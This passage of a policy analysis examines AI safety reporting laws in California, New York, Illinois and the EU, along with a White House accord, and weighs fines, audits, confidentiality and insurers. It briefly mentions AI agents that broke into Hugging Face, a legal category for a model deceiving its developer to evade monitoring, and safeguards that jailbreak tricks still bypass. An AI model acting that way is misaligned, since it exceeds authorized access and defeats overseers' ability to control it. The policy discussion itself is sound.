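Protecting developers who report honestly reduces the risk that finding a problem will lead to a penalty. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a flight rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which removes the names. Aircraft accidents and crimes don't qualify. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators from fining a developer on the basis of its own report, if it reported promptly, while still letting victims sue over any harm. If the protection also covered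 liability for harm, a developer could report a hazard, release the model anyway and avoid responsibility for the damage.

Developers also have their own reasons to test. They can't improve a model without measuring it, and business customers want to know how often it fails. OpenAI had to test GPT-6.1 Astra to learn that the model wasn't fit to release. A reporting duty is unlikely to stop tests like these, because a developer that gave them up would soon have a worse product.

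This commercial motive is weaker for tests that only look for catastrophic risks, because a good result wouldn't sell many subscriptions and a bad one could delay a release. That may be one reason why none of the leading companies had run human uplift trials on the models in the Future of Life Institute's index. Such trials are also slow and expensive, so we can't attribute their absence to fear of disclosure.

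Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how many tests developers ran before and after a reporting law, as Keogh and colleagues did with the insurance warning. They would need the developers' internal records, because public records wouldn't show the tests a developer decided not to run. They would also have to measure how difficult each test was, since a developer could run the same number of tests but make them easier to pass.

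## What do evaluation reporting rules tell regulators, and what stays private?

Reporting rules give regulators summaries of the safety tests that AI developers choose to run, and notice of some very serious accidents. American states require developers to publish results for the models they release, but reports on accidents and unreleased models are confidential. The European Union's regulator receives more detail, mostly in private. Independent checks on these reports are still rare, and the fines in the American laws are too small on their own to make lying unprofitable.

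### How can a regulator tell which firm is risky?

Suppose a regulator oversees two AI developers. The safe one causes an average of $1 million of harm a year, and the risky one causes $10 million. A precaution that costs $3 million a year would prevent 80% of the harm from either.

If the regulator makes both firms take the precaution, it prevents $8.8 million of harm at a cost of $6 million, a net gain of $2.8 million. If it makes only the risky firm do so, it prevents $8 million of harm at a cost of $3 million, a net gain of $5 million. Exempting the safe firm is better because that firm would spend $3 million to prevent $800,000 of harm.

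But the regulator can't tell which firm is risky. If it asks, the risky firm will call itself safe, because that saves $3 million and (in the simplest case) other people bear all the harm. To deter the lie, the expected fine has to be at least $3 million. If the regulator audits one firm in ten and an audit always uncovers a lie, the fine itself has to be at least $30 million.

More frequent audits allow smaller fines. If the regulator audits every firm that calls itself safe, a $3 million fine is enough to ensure that the risky firm gains nothing by lying, so only the safe firm needs an audit. Auditing is better than imposing the precaution on both firms as long as the audit costs less than $2.2 million. If audits miss half of all lies, the fine has to double.

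Liability also reduces the gain from lying. If the risky firm expected to pay for a quarter of the harm it caused, the precaution would save it $2 million in damages. It would then gain only $1 million by lying, and a $10 million fine with a one-in-ten chance of an audit would be enough to deter it.

The regulator could also do without audits by letting each firm choose between taking the precaution and paying for all the harm it causes. The safe firm would rather pay $1 million in damages than $3 million for the precaution. The risky firm would choose the precaution, because accepting liability would cost it at least $5 million. As in Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance market, the firms' choices would reveal their risk. But this works only if firms know their own risk and could pay for a disaster, and AI developers may not meet either condition.

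### Which rules apply in December 2026?

| Rule | Status | Reports on released models | Reports on internal use | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published by the release date | Confidential summary to the state, usually every three months | No outside check required | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published by the release date | As in California | A state office | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
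| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Published by the release date | As in California | An independent auditor, every year | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Sent to the EU's AI Office, normally before release | Only partly covered | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
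| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | None in the published schedule | None in the published schedule | An auditor that the company hires | None |

The main duties in all three state laws fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human supervision.

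For each new model, the developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. None of the state laws requires a specific test. A developer could comply by asking its model fifty questions about biological weapons or by running a months-long trial with biologists, if that was what its own framework described.

New York's wording is a little stricter than California's. California's framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York's has to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026). *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) also lets New York's new AI office add reporting duties without another law.

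Developers have some control over when the duties apply. SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides that it has changed a model enough to need a new report. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card in March 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. If OpenAI reasonably treated Pro as a version of a model it had already reported on, the law may have required nothing more.

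Even whether a model is covered can depend on private information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above the 10^26 threshold and about fifteen between that and the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. Developers often keep their computing use secret, so other models may well be above the higher threshold. SB 53 requires a state department to consider, when recommending changes to the definitions, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

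The EU act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice sets out one way to comply. It lists risks that signatories must always assess, including loss of control and help with cyberattacks, but lets them choose the exact tests. Signatories must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find suitable experts. The second exception would weaken the rule if many companies needed evaluators at the same time and there weren't enough of them.

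The act covers models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. The state laws do require developers to report any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But SB 53 lets the developer replace the usual three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule", and the state receives only a summary.

### Could Washington override the states?

No federal law had overridden the state rules by December 2026. According to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems as of 4 November. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it.

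The Trump administration still wants a single, lighter national law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged the California and New York laws, but that Illinois's audit requirement could make its law a more likely target.

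OpenAI has proposed a compromise it calls "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress would write the main provisions of the state laws into federal law and then stop the states from adding their own. Developers would deal with one regulator instead of several. But if the federal law were too weak, California could no longer pass stronger rules to protect its residents.

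The federal government gets some of its information through voluntary agreements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, so the government may learn about a dangerous ability before the public or the states do. It has no general power to make a developer sign such an agreement.

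### Are the fines large enough?

In the two-firm example, California's fine would not deter the risky firm even if the state caught every lie, because the firm would pay $1 million and save $3 million. New York and Illinois can fine firms up to $3 million for later violations, which would exactly cancel the savings if they caught the firm every time.

One dishonest report could involve several violations, such as making a false statement and failing to follow the framework. But if the firm saves $3 million by lying and has a 10% chance of getting caught, deterring it would take 30 violations at $1 million each. A real developer might save far more than $3 million by avoiding a delay to a major release.

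New York can also charge a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, for failing to file a required disclosure statement, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) contains a stronger threat, as it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement.

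EU fines can be much larger, up to $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue. Even a 1% chance of paying that much would outweigh the $3 million saving. But the European Commission first has to discover and prove the breach, and it can then impose less than the maximum.

Besides fines, a developer that lies could face lawsuits, lose customers or have its insurance cancelled. Employees can make a lie more likely to be discovered, and SB 53 protects some of those who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a false report would have to rely on California's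 general whistleblower law.

The state laws penalize companies for breaking their own frameworks, so a developer may be able to avoid penalties without lying, simply by promising little. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that fails a specific hacking test, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Only the first promise would be easy for the attorney general to enforce. New York's requirement for detail should help, but developers still decide how strict their promises are.

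### What has the first year of reporting shown?

The best early evidence is OpenAI's accidental break-in at Hugging Face, which California's SB 53 didn't cover, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, says the omission was a mistake.

The law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident count. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in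 that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four categories.

The EU code is broader. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A break-in could therefore count as a cybersecurity breach even if it hurt nobody. It would still be uncertain whether the rule applied to an incident like OpenAI's, because an unreleased model ran most of the agents.

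Outsiders know much less about the other reports. Under SB 53, developers can use ordinary system cards and model cards if they contain the required information, so companies that already published good ones may have had little to add. California's first anonymized summary of incidents is due in January 2027 at the earliest, and New York's comes a year later. Developers send their full EU reports to the AI Office, so the public can't judge how thorough they are.

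*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, still considers the law a critical first step. It argues that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, so they should first make developers produce evidence and then check it. It accepts that California needs more capacity to assess models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the result, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the reports.

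### Should the reports be public?

Suppose a developer finds that 3 of 40 known tricks still get past its safeguards. Publishing the three would let attackers use them, but if the developer says only that its safeguards are "adequate", customers learn almost nothing. It could safely disclose the three to a regulator, which could check a month later whether they still work.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that California requires developers to publish their disclosures, while the EU requires comparable disclosures to go directly to regulators. California lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

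Publishing a report lets researchers, journalists and customers check it, so the public doesn't have to rely on one government office to spot a problem. But a public disclosure rule also gives developers a reason to be vague, because anything they admit may appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and it can discourage them from testing. Developers can be franker in confidential reports and have less reason to avoid testing.

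California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public-records law, so if a confidential report warns of a danger and the regulator does nothing, the public may never know. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that New York has a similar exemption for incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours.

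Confidential reporting also depends on regulators having staff who understand the reports. New York is setting up a research centre with more than 80 researchers to test advanced AI systems and safety frameworks, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. The state's attorney general has also announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A smaller state could hardly afford both a research centre and an enforcement unit of its own.

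Sharing reports would reduce the duplication. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a system financial regulators already use. Sharing could also help regulators notice when a developer tells two states different things, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

### Can insurers use what regulators receive?

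Insurers can read the published reports, but the state laws give them no special access to the confidential ones. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list doesn't include private companies. Only officials with a specific need to know may see internal-use summaries.

New York's AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The department might know about a serious incident at a developer while an insurer it supervises is renewing that developer's policy. The insurer couldn't get the incident report through a public-records request.

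The anonymized yearly summaries will be of limited use. Suppose five developers had ten incidents between them, and one developer had six of those. An insurer that sees only the total can calculate an average of two each and set a price for the group. But each developer knows its own number, so the one with six has a reason to buy more cover at the average price. The summary would improve the insurer's overall estimate without reducing adverse selection. With so few developers, the state can't reveal much more without making it obvious which company it is describing.

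An insurer can get around this by asking the developer for copies of what it sent to the state. SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer from sharing its own reports, and an insurer could refuse to sell cover without them. A copy of an official report is also more believable than an answer written for an underwriter, because the developer can be fined for misleading the state. SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside official documents. Read literally, it could cover a false answer on an insurance form, unless the developer gave it reasonably and in good faith.

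These reports would be most useful for insuring frontier developers themselves against catastrophes. An insurer would learn little from them about wrong refunds, leaked files and other everyday mistakes, because the state laws are about deaths and billion-dollar losses. An insurer covering a shop's chatbot would still have to test the chatbot or wait for claims.

### Who joins a voluntary scheme?

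Voluntary schemes attract companies that can join cheaply. Suppose a scheme requires the $3 million precaution from the earlier example and brings each member good publicity worth $1 million. Only firms that already take the precaution will join. Customers can then identify careful firms by their membership, but the scheme hasn't prevented any harm. If nobody checks whether members take the precaution, firms that don't take it will join too, and customers will learn nothing from membership.

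The White House accord could easily become the second kind of scheme. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the new schedule:

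- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord also has no penalty for missing a deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then give the auditor very little to examine.

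Both open and secretive companies have signed, so the list of signatories doesn't distinguish between them. SpaceX signed, as Anthropic did, even though it owns xAI, which had one of the two lowest scores in the 2025 transparency index. Publishing audit findings could change that, since a company with something to hide would then have a reason to withdraw.

Meta signed the accord, but in July 2025 it had refused to sign the EU code, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. This is roughly what we would expect if companies avoid the schemes that could burden them, although Meta may also have had good reasons for its objections. The act still applies to Meta, and a company that doesn't sign the code has to show the EU that it complies in some other way.

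### Would independent audits help?

Independent audits address the regulator's problem most directly because they raise the chance of catching a false report. CSIS reports that early versions of the RAISE Act and a July 2025 version of SB 53 required outside evaluation, but both final laws dropped it. Illinois kept the audit requirement in its bill, which passed the state House 110 to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

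From 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of their published documents. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, identify any important failures to comply, and explain its own methods and conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

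The usual objections to audits are that they cost too much and put trade secrets at risk. Cost seems the weaker objection for companies with over $500 million in revenue, although an audit that delayed a release could cost far more than the auditor's fee. A shortage of auditors may be more serious. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, while the companies in the White House accord gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor. Illinois lets developers impose security and confidentiality rules on the auditor, which should protect trade secrets but could also slow an unwelcome investigation.

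Box-ticking is harder to prevent. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The auditor might confirm that the company ran the tests it promised without checking whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model. Even a good test changes little if the company can ignore the result. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise to automatically hold back a model that had failed independent safety tests.

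Auditors may also be too lenient with the companies that pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

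States could copy that arrangement for AI, but rechecking would be harder. Pollution has a unit of measurement and a legal limit, while two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer's hacking tests were thorough enough. Illinois and the White House accord both let the developer choose its auditor.

Some policy researchers favor light rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly prefers disclosure to rigid technical requirements or approval before release. A fixed list of tests could go out of date within months, which is a stronger argument against writing particular tests into law than against letting an independent auditor choose them.

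California is moving beyond disclosure. In 2026 it passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes further recommendations, which the state released in November. Under these, the state would set minimum safety standards itself, so a company could no longer pass an audit by promising very little. The state would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. These are only recommendations so far, and the state would still have to decide how large the fine for a false report should be.
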